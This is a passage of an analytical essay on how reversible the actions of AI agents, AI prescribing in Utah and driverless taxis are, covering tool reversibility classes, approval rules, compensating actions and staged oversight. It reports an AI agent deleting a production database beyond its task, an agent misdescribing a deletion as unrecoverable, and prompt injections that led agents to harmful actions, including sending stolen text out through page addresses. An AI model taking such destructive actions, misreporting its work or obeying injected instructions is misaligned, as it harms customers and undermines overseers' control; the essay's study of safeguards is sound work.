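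Delayed deletion is a fail-safe design because the customer can recover from a wrong deletion even if the agent doesn't recognise its mistake and a tired approver misses it. Somebody still has to notice in time. Crane noticed within minutes, but if an agent deletes a volume at six on a Friday evening, the deletion becomes final at six on Sunday evening, before most offices reopen.

The delay also protects only against the deletion of a whole volume. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a later customer, docrocket-mad, described running a command that erases tables inside a database but leaves the volume in place. A reply in the thread said Railway could do nothing unless the customer had set up backups. The customer pointed out that Railway had described keeping off-site disaster backups for everyone. PocketOS had received a recovery that other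 customers could not count on. Railway's documentation still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and recommends separate exports for that case.

Abdelwahab goes too far in claiming that an agent cannot "go rogue" if it uses Railway's official connector, which offers only a fixed set of tools. An agent can misuse a permitted tool, and the PocketOS agent reached the database by a route Railway had not designed for agents.

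### Five classes of reversibility

"Reversible" is therefore too coarse a label, because the same deletion can be trivial or ruinous depending on who has a copy and who can restore it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes instead and applies them to 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI systems to other software.

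| Class | What recovery involves | Suggested rule for the agent | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing has changed, as when the agent reads a file | Act freely | 333 (62.1%) |
| R1, restorable | The agent or its user can put back exactly what was there | Act, then notify | 31 (5.8%) |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | 18 (3.4%) |
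| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 (7.3%) |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone | 115 (21.5%) |

Most of the tools only read. Of the 203 that can change something, 115 are in the worst class.

Exact restoration, R1, is possible only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, whoever is responsible for the action can already write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime.

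PocketOS failed the second requirement. A copy existed, but only Railway could restore it, which makes the deletion R3 at best. With the 48-hour delay, a customer can undo the same command without Railway's help, so it comes much closer to R1, though the service would still be down until someone did. Lemkin could run Replit's rollback himself, so the deletion the agent had described as R4 was nearer to R1.

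Because of the third requirement, nobody can undo a disclosure. If an agent emails a customer list to the wrong company, it may be able to delete the message from its own server and even from the recipient's, but the recipient may already have read or copied the list. A backup doesn't help, because the sender never lost the data. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, and their system doesn't let an organisation lower that class.

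For other actions, the class can depend on small details. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when an agent closes a browser tab containing a half-written text. Reopening the tab restored text in a plain text box in Firefox and in Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, but not in Safari. All three browsers lost text in the richer editors that many websites use for formatted writing. A label for "close tab" that ignored the browser and the website would therefore sometimes be wrong. The system assumes R4 for tools it doesn't recognise, because a mistake in that direction is safer.

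### Disagreement over the labels

The 536 labels are drafts written with AI assistance. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 and rated 148. Sufi's rating matched the draft in 75 cases (50.7 per cent), was more severe in 67 and was milder in six.

Disagreement was greatest over R1, the class that matters most for autonomy because it lets an agent change things without asking. The sample included all 31 tools with the draft label R1, and Sufi agreed with that label for only one of them. At the extremes, Sufi agreed on 28 of 34 R0 tools and 30 of 34 R4 tools. The sample deliberately included many tools from the rare middle classes, so the match rate would be about 74 per cent if weighted to the mix in the full list.

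This check was not independent, because Sufi is one of the paper's two authors and for 139 of the 148 ratings he approved an AI's proposals in batches. Some of the disagreement was about scope, for example whether to count a notification that goes out automatically when a file changes. Even so, an organisation should try undoing an action before it lets an agent take that action alone based on a draft R1 label.

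### Which actions a rule would stop

Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see where different rules would have made it stop and ask a person. In 949 of the runs, the benchmark's designers had planted a prompt injection. The attack succeeded in 47 of these, and Waghmare and Sufi could link 29 of those successes to a particular action.

A simple rule that requires approval before any action that changes something would have stopped 18 of the 29 actions. Waghmare and Sufi's own rule would have stopped all 29. Once the agent has read any data in a session, their rule treats every later action that could send data out as a possible disclosure, unless the destination is on an approved list. Opening a web page counts as such an action, because an agent can put stolen text into the address it requests. When they counted page visits as ordinary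 reading instead, the rule stopped only 18, losing all 11 extra catches.

Over 1,209 runs without an attack, the stricter rule triggered 1,904 approval requests, only nine more than the simple rule's 1,895. All nine came from the 97 runs taken from the same benchmark as the attacks, where requests rose from 76 to 85, or about 12 per cent. The other 1,112 runs were customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, and in these the two rules always triggered the same number of requests.

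That may still be worthwhile. The larger problem is that both rules would have interrupted more than a fifth of the 8,761 actions in the ordinary runs, and Brandwine, at Amazon, expects such repeated requests to make approvers careless. The recordings also cannot show whether a person asked to approve the 29 harmful actions would have refused.

### Undoing a colleague's work

Restoring a saved copy can also undo later work, as in the example of two agents changing the number of servers for one website. Waghmare and Sufi tested this by having a program edit a file, in some cases adding a later edit by a colleague, and then trying to undo the first edit in three ways.

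Restoring the saved snapshot worked when nobody else had touched the file, but in all eight tests where a colleague had edited it later, it also erased the colleague's work. A more cautious method restored the snapshot only if the file had not changed since the agent's edit, so in those eight tests it did nothing and left the problem to a person. The third method, a three-way merge, compares the original, the agent's version and the current version. In all four tests where the two edits were in different paragraphs, it removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. Where both had changed the same line, it left the decision to a person.

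In databases too, undoing an agent's action can destroy someone else's work. In one test, the agent created a table and another person then added a row to it. Deleting the table also deleted that person's row, but a check comparing the database before and after would have reported a perfect recovery, because the database was back in exactly its original state. In Git, which programmers use to track versions of their code, the standard command for undoing the latest change removed a colleague's change from the history and left the agent's in place.

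PocketOS could have run into this too. By the time Railway recovered Friday's data, PocketOS was running on its three-month-old backup. Any booking a rental firm entered over the weekend existed only in that older copy, so someone would have had to merge that copy with the recovered data.

### Compensating actions

Where exact restoration is impossible, an organisation can sometimes compensate. Database engineers worked out how to do this systematically in the 1980s. A database normally treats a group of changes as a single transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. To guarantee this, it may have to block others from using the affected records until the transaction ends. This is fine for a bank transfer that takes a fraction of a second, but not for a job that takes hours.

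In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga. It divides a long job into short steps, each of which takes effect immediately, and pairs each step with a compensating action. If T₁, T₂ and T₃ are the steps and C₁, C₂ and C₃ the actions that compensate for them, a saga that fails at the fourth step runs

T₁, T₂, T₃, C₃, C₂, C₁.

Suppose an agent arranging a business trip books a flight, reserves a hotel and emails the client to confirm the date, then discovers that the traveller cannot get a visa in time. It works backwards, sending the client a correction, cancelling the hotel and cancelling the flight. The company still pays a cancellation fee for the flight, and the client has received two confusing emails. If the agent had checked the visa first and emailed the client last, it would have had nothing to correct.

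Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, apply this idea to agents whose users change their minds halfway through a task. They argue that an agent's flexibility is limited by what it has already done. If a new instruction conflicts with an action that the agent can compensate for but not undo, some loss is unavoidable. If it conflicts with an irreversible action, nobody can fully satisfy it. The proof is short because this follows almost directly from their definitions. In practice, a more capable model can avoid some bad actions, but it can't unsend an email any better than a weak model can. To make recovery easier, someone has to change the tools or the order of the steps.

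They also show that an agent should return only to the point just before the earliest conflicting action if costs rise the further back it goes. In 1,008 simulated runs, agents that did this produced about as good results as agents that restarted from scratch, and wasted about a fifteenth as many completed steps.

Compensation needs more judgement than restoration, because somebody has to decide what counts as acceptable. A refund may satisfy a customer who was charged twice, but not one who missed a rent payment because of the double charge. A compensating action can also fail, for instance if a hotel refuses to cancel a booking. STRATUS, the cloud repair system, avoids much of this difficulty by rejecting commands that it cannot undo. That is possible in a data centre, but the same rule would prevent an agent from sending any email.

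In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) built an interface that labels each of an agent's actions as reversible, compensable or irreversible. A separate program checks the screen for what has changed instead of relying on the agent's report, a check that Lemkin lacked. In a study of 37 people, participants felt more in control of recovery and trusted the agent more than they did with a chat interface, although the agent's results were the same with both. That extra trust is useful only if the labels are correct, and Sufi's review suggests that they are hard to get right.

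### How often agents do something irreversible

More than a fifth of the tools that Waghmare and Sufi listed are irreversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) estimates that only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions are irreversible. The two figures are compatible because the first counts tools that an agent could use and the second counts actions that agents took.

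A tool appears once in the list of 536 whether agents use it constantly or never. Anthropic instead sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are requests that agents built on its models made to other software. If an agent reads files 999 times and deletes a database once, one of its two tools is irreversible, but only 0.1 per cent of its calls are. Nearly half of the sampled calls were for software engineering, where agents repeatedly read and edit files, which lowers the percentage of irreversible calls.

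Zhai and colleagues treat the share of an agent's tools that are hard to reverse as the share of its actions that are. They define ρ as the share of a task's tools that only read or are exactly reversible, and conclude that a run of n steps will include at least (1 − ρ)n actions that are difficult or impossible to undo. For the tools in Waghmare and Sufi's list, ρ is 364/536, or 0.68, so a run of 1,000 steps would include about 320 such actions. That would be true only if the agent used every tool equally often. Anthropic's estimate implies about eight irreversible actions in 1,000, though it leaves out actions whose effects can be compensated for.

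Definitions of an irreversible action also differ. Anthropic gives an email to a customer as an example. Waghmare and Sufi would agree, but Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable.

Anthropic's figure is also uncertain, because Claude classified each call from its context and could not tell real work from tests. It might well have missed the PocketOS deletion because, if the agent's account is accurate, everything leading up to the command would have suggested that the agent was removing a test volume.

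Even a low percentage of irreversible calls can cause serious harm. The PocketOS agent deleted the database with a single call, and at 0.8 per cent, Anthropic's sample alone would include about 8,000 irreversible calls. The percentage is useful for estimating how many approvals a rule would require, but the worst single action has to be judged from the list of tools the agent can use.

Anthropic found that 80 per cent of the calls came from agents with some apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73 per cent seemed to have a person involved in some way. The second figure is an upper bound, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. People were involved in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones.

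People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it act without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the work, and argues that regulators should not require approval for every action.

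That is reasonable for edits to a file with a saved history, but the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, which was too fast for anyone to interrupt. If only eight calls in 1,000 are irreversible, a person could review those eight carefully, if they can be identified first. The agent is unlikely to recognise them when it is mistaken about which database it is deleting. The provider can see whether a live service is using a volume, and can ask the customer to confirm the deletion through a channel the agent does not control.

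## Prescription renewals by AI in Utah

In Utah, an AI system made by the company Doctronic decides whether to renew patients' prescriptions. Nobody can take back a pill once a patient has swallowed it, whereas Railway could restore PocketOS's database from copies it still held. In the first phase of the trial, a physician must approve each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. Later, physicians are to check renewals only after the AI has sent them, and eventually to check only a sample.

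### Suspending the rules for one company

In 2024, Utah's legislature set up a regulatory sandbox for AI, in which a regulator suspends particular rules for a limited time so that a company can test a product under supervision. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs the sandbox, but each suspension needs the consent of the agency that enforces the rule. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* describes two earlier agreements, one for a mental health app that schools can offer to teenagers and one for software that helps diagnose dental conditions.

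The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms for Doctronic. The parties signed it in October 2025, although its heading still includes the word "draft". The state's Division of Professional Licensing agreed not to act against Doctronic for letting software authorise renewals, which Utah otherwise reserves for licensed prescribers. It also agreed not to discipline a physician for being the named prescriber on those renewals, if the physician has no direct contact with the patient. An injured patient can still sue. Either Doctronic or the Office can end the agreement at any time, for any reason, which would stop the trial but not recall medicine that pharmacies had already handed out.

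Utah cannot waive federal law. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that federal law does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. The FDA has not cleared any autonomous prescribing service, according to *The Clinician's Veto* (2026). *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) argues that Doctronic's software meets the FDA's definition of a medical device. If the FDA enforced that definition, it could presumably halt the trial regardless of Utah's results.

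The pilot addresses a real problem. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, an otherwise wary commentary, Mello (2026) points out that many patients struggle to afford or reach a physician and that many long-term prescriptions hardly change from year to year. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites estimates that 22.1 per cent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and that not taking prescribed medicine is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Easier renewals could prevent only some of those deaths, since people also skip medicines because they forget them, dislike the side effects or can't afford them. Doctronic charged $4 per renewal at launch, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

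### From the request to the pharmacy

A patient first proves their identity through an outside verification service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system reads the drug and dose from the photograph and looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed medicines. The AI then asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and whether the patient has had side effects. It also asks about allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. It then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician.

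Much of the clinical information therefore comes from the patient. The Office's memorandum lists what a record of dispensed medicines may leave out, such as a blood test showing kidney damage, a pregnancy, or a hospital's decision to stop the drug. The Office argues that telehealth companies and emergency departments also often prescribe without full records. It concedes, however, that an emergency doctor can examine the patient, and that missing history matters most in long-term treatment, the kind for which Doctronic renews prescriptions.

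The Office considered requiring access to a patient's health record or a free telehealth appointment for renewals, but decided that this would shut out many of the people the pilot is meant to help. It recommended instead that Doctronic offer both and record why patients decline. That compromise is reasonable while a physician reviews every case, but harder to defend without that review, because a mistaken renewal is least likely to be caught later by a doctor if the patient has no regular one.

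The physician who originally prescribed the drug may not hear of the renewal. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the company leaves it to patients to tell their doctors, although it sends its data to Surescripts, where other record systems can find it. Automatically notifying the original prescriber would be an easy extra check, since that physician may know the treatment was supposed to end.

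### Three phases of review

The agreement sets out three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician licensed in Utah reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals directly to the pharmacy, and physicians review every one afterwards.
3. After that, physicians review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. They also analyse the escalated cases every quarter and the whole system once a year.

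Phase one is an approval gate. Phase two resembles a canary release, except that physicians check every case afterwards.

Press accounts differ on whether the 250 cases are a single total or a separate total for each class of drug, and both versions have been correct at different times. The signed agreement counts the first 250 patients overall. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the Office later changed this rule but does not give the date. Each medication group now moves to phase two separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the Office has approved the move.

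The new rule is much better because, under the old one, Doctronic could have collected most of its 250 cases from common blood pressure pills and then started renewing blood thinners without prior review. The agreement lists nine drug classes. If the medication groups match these classes, physicians will review at least 2,250 renewals in advance before every group has left phase one. A rarely used group could stay in phase one for a long time, which is sensible because the AI would have little experience with it.

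Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will check 10 per cent of cases in phase two, but the agreement requires a review of every case in that phase. Sampling begins only in phase three.

Reviewing a renewal after its release can prevent less harm than reviewing it before. If a physician finds a mistake before the patient collects the medicine, Doctronic can ask the pharmacy to cancel it. After that, someone has to persuade the patient to stop taking it, a compensating action that may come too late. The agreement sets no deadline for the reviews in phase two. A short one would help, as would starting with 30-day supplies, because a mistaken 90-day renewal can do harm for three times as long.

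In phase three, most mistakes would reach patients without being reviewed. Suppose Doctronic renews 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 20 are wrong. A random 5 per cent sample would contain, on average, one of the 20. The sample might show Doctronic that it had a problem, but it would not help the other 19 patients unless the company then checked the unreviewed cases.

The agreement is also weak as a stage gate. Doctronic must record how often physicians agree with the AI, among other measures, but the agreement sets no minimum rate. Utah's later agreement with Legion Health, a psychiatry clinic, does set one. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with Legion's AI in more than 98 per cent of the first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000.

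### Cases the AI must not decide

Several fail-safe rules apply in every phase:

- The AI cannot renew controlled substances, injectable drugs, short courses of antibiotics or drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.
- It cannot start a new prescription or change a dose.
- It must pass a case to a physician when the information conflicts, the case is too complex or the patient may be having complications from the drug. A patient can also ask for a physician at any point.
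- Doctronic must tell pharmacists that a renewal came from an AI, and a pharmacist with doubts can refer it to one of the company's physicians.
- A patient can have only a limited number of renewals before seeing a clinician in person or by video.

The ban on controlled substances is the easiest to enforce because it doesn't depend on the AI's judgement. An outside security firm tested whether hostile users could manipulate the system and found potential vulnerabilities. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, says that hard stops prevent unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances and that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely. This is more reassuring about addictive drugs than about the rest of the list, because a person trying to manipulate the AI is not a typical user, and an ordinary heart drug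 can also be dangerous to someone who shouldn't have it.

Automatic escalation is a weaker safeguard because it relies on the AI to recognise cases it can't handle. The AI can escalate a patient who mentions blood in their urine, but it will miss the symptom if the patient doesn't mention it and the AI doesn't ask. Pharmacists provide a more independent check. They may know the patient and can see other prescriptions, though they too lack the full medical history.

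The Office has since corrected the drug list by removing two drugs, reducing it from 192 entries to 190. One was a headache medicine containing butalbital, a barbiturate that can cause dependence. The other was flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones.

In May the Office also proposed tighter rules for some drugs that remained on the list. Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban or rivaroxaban, for example, the AI would have to ask about signs of bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations, and any worrying answer would send the case to a physician. The first supply would last 30 days, and the patient would have to see a physician after about 90 days. The Office also wanted current laboratory results on file, which seems to conflict with its claim that the list already excluded drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring.

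For all these rules, the safe state is a handover to a physician. But unlike a browser agent's unfinished purchase, a delayed renewal can cause harm, because the patient may run out of medicine while waiting. Utah law reduces this risk by letting pharmacists dispense an emergency supply of many medicines, either for 30 days or in the quantity last dispensed. For handovers to be safe, Doctronic needs enough physicians to deal with them quickly.

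### The first five months

Doctronic's main evidence before the pilot was its own study of 500 urgent-care video visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 per cent of cases. Urgent care mostly concerns new complaints, so the study provides little evidence of how well the AI can judge whether someone should stay on a drug they have taken for years. The study also does not test the AI on the information it would have in Utah.

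In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended a renewal in 72 per cent of cases and escalated the other 28 per cent. The first physician agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, about the rest. A second physician then reviewed those cases. In 97 per cent of all recommended renewals, either the first or the second physician found the renewal appropriate. Physicians considered 31 per cent of the escalations overcautious.

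The percentages have different bases, so it helps to convert them into a typical 100 requests:

| What happened | Requests out of 100 |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, and the first physician agreed | 66 |
| AI recommended renewal, and only the second physician agreed | 4 |
| AI recommended renewal, and neither physician agreed | 2 |
| AI escalated the case, and the physician agreed | 19 |
| AI escalated the case, and the physician thought it overcautious | 9 |

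The two renewals that neither physician supported are the most important, because in phase two they would have gone straight to the pharmacy. They were not necessarily harmful, since a physician who wants a blood test first may well renew the drug after seeing the result. But at a rate of two in every 100 requests, there would soon be many doubtful renewals if the service became popular.

Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases. Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small, but neither it nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases. Without that number, nobody can tell how much chance affected the 91 per cent figure. Even 250 cases would be too few to rule out rare but serious mistakes.

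The method behind the 97 per cent figure also favours the AI. According to Fierce Healthcare, a second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had not approved the renewal, so the second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. Doctronic should also have sent some of the approved cases to a second physician, who might have objected to a few of them. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, makes a better comparison. It states that physicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other, but it does not give the rates.

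Physicians also judged the renewals using the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, the reviewer might not have known that anything was missing. A better test would have physicians interview some of the same patients independently, or compare the AI's notes with full medical records where these exist.

After about three months, the Office reported that it knew of no serious safety incidents. It had also seen Doctronic's analysis of the cases where the AI and the physicians disagreed, in which Doctronic rated the risk from none to "minor-to-moderate". The lack of incidents is only weak evidence that the AI is safe, because a physician had approved every renewal. The Office had no robust evidence of benefits either. Most of the planned measurements of benefit come in later phases, and until then patients still have to wait for a physician's approval.

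The AI was overcautious in escalating nine of every 100 requests. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests, but the Office wrote in its data sheet that overcaution is "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. The evidence from phase one would also be weaker for a tuned version. A version that approves more of the nine will probably also approve some of the 19 that physicians thought it was right to escalate. Physicians should therefore review the new version's renewals before release, as they did the old one's.

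### The medical board asks for a suspension

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board argued that each renewal requires a clinical decision, because a dose may need changing or a new drug may interact with the old one. It warned that patients who keep renewing without an assessment could stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years. It also complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live.

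The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a licensed physician was still reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They added that other medical professionals had vetted the plan, that the board's role was advisory, and that the board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting. They also invited the board to review the pilot's data and help evaluate future proposals.

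The state's main argument is sound for phase one. A physician approves each renewal, so the immediate risk to patients is fairly low, and stopping the trial would end a source of evidence. But the argument does not justify moving to phase two, because the review that makes phase one safe would take place after the renewal is released. The board's complaint about being left out is stronger. Doctronic's proposal had described the pilot as a chance for the board to learn, and members with prescribing experience could have questioned flecainide before the launch.

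Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, supported the suspension. It warned that physicians under pressure to work quickly might approve renewals without properly reviewing them, a concern similar to Brandwine's about Amazon. The early results are some evidence against this, because physicians asked for more information in 9 per cent of the recommended renewals. But that rate comes from the first months of a closely watched trial, and physicians might become less attentive once there are thousands of requests.

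The American College of Physicians took a narrower position, urging the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence showed they were safe and effective. This seems the best of the three positions. It would let phase one continue but require stronger evidence before phase two, and patients would lose little, because the AI could still collect the medical history and save physicians time.

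The state and the board have since set up a joint working group, and the state has started an independent evaluation.

### Liability and scope creep

Mello's first concern was who would pay if an AI's renewal injured someone. In its terms of service, Doctronic stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, a patient would need more than 50 renewals in six months to raise the cap above $200.

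In its May memorandum the Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. It now prohibits companies in the scheme from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm and requires them to insure themselves or carry malpractice insurance that covers AI, as Doctronic does. These changes make compensation more likely, but Mello says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that the courts have not yet worked out how liability applies, mostly because nobody has brought the question to them.

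The Office states in its answers to common questions that each renewal carries a licensed physician's name and that professional licensing standards still apply. Under the Doctronic agreement, however, the state will not discipline a physician simply for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, though a patient could still sue. In phase three, that physician may never see most of the renewals, so the name on the label would suggest more personal oversight than there was.

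Her second concern was scope creep. She warned that a vendor can change a tool after it is adopted with less scrutiny than it first received, and that approving one use of AI can quickly lead to many others. Doctronic already hopes to add injectable drugs, including some for diabetes, once the system has proved safe. Its founders have also talked to officials in other states. Expanding the drug list would not be a problem if each new group had to start again in phase one, as the rule on medication groups seems to require.

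Mello also expected that patients would miss useful appointments. Physicians often let a prescription run out so that the patient has to come in and they can check for other problems. Doctronic's limit on repeated renewals preserves some of these visits, but measuring how many checks patients miss would require comparing them with similar patients outside the pilot.

The state has acted on some of her criticism. In March she objected that nobody had planned an independent evaluation, and the state later started one. It also put her on its healthcare AI advisory group.

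### From renewals to new prescriptions

About seven months into the pilot, Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic was still in phase one. The agreement's first term ended in October 2026. The Office can extend it, but has said in its published answers only that any continuation would need a new decision. The independent evaluation alone would make an extension worthwhile, especially if the evaluators recheck the renewals that Doctronic's physicians approved as well as those they questioned.

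Utah has expanded the sandbox without waiting for that evaluation. Legion Health and August AI have agreements covering prescription renewals. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care* explains that Legion's AI handles only stable patients on existing medicines, such as common treatments for anxiety and depression. The AI must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or a pregnancy. Expect Fitness may also use AI to assess patients and recommend physical therapy exercises.

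Nolla Health's agreement goes further than any of these because its AI may diagnose mild acne and start a new prescription. It can choose only from approved creams and similar treatments applied to the skin. It cannot treat children, pregnant or breastfeeding women, or people with severe acne, and it cannot prescribe pills. The main differences from the earlier pilots are in how much review the state requires:

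| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Renewal of about 190 drugs | Renewal of some psychiatric drugs | Diagnosis and new prescriptions for mild acne |
| Review before release | One physician | One physician | Two independent physicians |
| Condition for reviewing afterwards instead | 250 filled prescriptions per medication group and the Office's approval, with no agreement rate in the contract | More than 98 per cent agreement on 250 requests | At least 95 per cent agreement over hundreds of cases, and no missed hard stops |
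| Long-term review | 5 to 10 per cent a month | A random monthly sample | At least 10 per cent a month |

The newer agreements have better stage gates. Doctronic's reported 91 per cent agreement would not meet either of the newer standards, and its more generous figure of 97 per cent would meet only Nolla's, although the companies may not measure agreement in the same way. Nolla's threshold is lower than Legion's even though its AI makes more decisions. The lower threshold is defensible because the wrong acne cream usually does less harm than a wrongly continued psychiatric drug, and a separate ban on missed hard stops covers the worst mistakes.

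For Nolla and Expect Fitness, the state also requires a report within 24 hours of any critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event. Such a report immediately pauses the autonomous work and restores human review of every case. This fail-safe rule can't help a patient who has already been harmed, but it is a good way to protect later patients because nobody has to decide during an emergency whether the event is serious enough to justify restoring human review.

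*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reported in October that Intermountain and University of Utah Health, two of the state's large health systems, had signed on. The state's slides for the medical board mention about 40 more proposals. The Office has said that it is less willing to test a use when the possible harm is greater and harder to undo. It will need enough independent reviewers to apply this principle to each proposal, or the companies' own physicians will again supply most of the evidence.

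## Driverless taxis in a city power cut

A collision can't be undone, and neither can taking a pill. In Utah a physician can read each prescription renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, but a car in traffic may have to brake within a fraction of a second, too quickly for anyone to approve it first. Driverless taxis therefore rely mainly on fail-safe design, which means that a car stops if it can't continue safely. Waymo, the largest American operator, has a good crash record with this approach. But during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, its cars stopped more than 1,500 times, and some of them blocked an ambulance and fire crews.

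### Stopping as the safe state

Engineers call a driverless car's safe state its minimal risk condition, which Waymo (2020) describes as a fallback that brings the vehicle to a safe stop. According to Waymo's advice to riders, the car pulls over or, if necessary, stops in the road. Fox News reports that a second onboard computer can stop the car if the main one fails. A train's air brake also stops the train when something fails, but a train has the track to itself, while a stopped car may block other road users.

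A Waymo car may also wait when it is working normally. For example, it treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes asks a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to cross and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that these agents answer the car's requests with advice, which its software can reject, and do not drive the car or watch it continuously. In February 2026 about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

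The software's ability to reject bad advice may be weaker than it sounds. Senator Markey's office cites a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car as a reason to doubt it. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies that answered the senator's inquiry disclosed how often remote staff step in, so no one outside the industry knows how heavily the cars depend on them.

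Whether a car waiting in a traffic lane has reached a safe state is also debatable. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith wants the engineering standard that defines the minimal risk condition to set a minimum for what counts as one. He says a car that pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not is arguably "level 3", meaning it still needs a person to take over, rather than "level 4", the usual label for driverless taxis.

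### From employees to the public

Waymo introduced the service in San Francisco in small steps. Employees rode first, and Waymo (2021) announced in *Welcoming our first riders in San Francisco* that invited residents would join them, with a specialist still behind the wheel. In March 2022 Waymo removed the specialist, but only on employees' rides. Mawakana (2022) wrote in *To our fellow San Franciscans* that the company had first measured the software's performance against its safety criteria. Residents started riding without a specialist late that year. Waymo received the state permit to charge for these driverless rides in August 2023 (Waymo, 2023). It admitted people gradually from a waiting list before opening the service to everyone in June 2024 (Waymo, 2024).

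The cars may drive only in an approved area and under approved conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain. California also issues permits in stages. *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed ruling by the California Public Utilities Commission, describes pilot programmes with and without a driver, followed by full deployment. A regulator therefore controlled some of the stage gates. Waymo has its own too, and its *Safe to deploy* (2025) refers to twelve acceptance criteria that the company applies before putting its software on the road.

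Waymo tested freeway driving in a separate sequence, which went much worse. Its *From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing* (2024) announced driverless freeway trips in Phoenix, again for employees first. In April and May 2026, after the public had gained access, several cars failed to detect closed ramps and construction zones. Waymo paused freeway rides in four cities and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles. In November, despite the corrections, more cars entered a construction closure, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo will keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, which returns it to the first stage. The minimal risk condition did not help in these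 incidents, because a car has to detect a problem before it can stop in response.

### The crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
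|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

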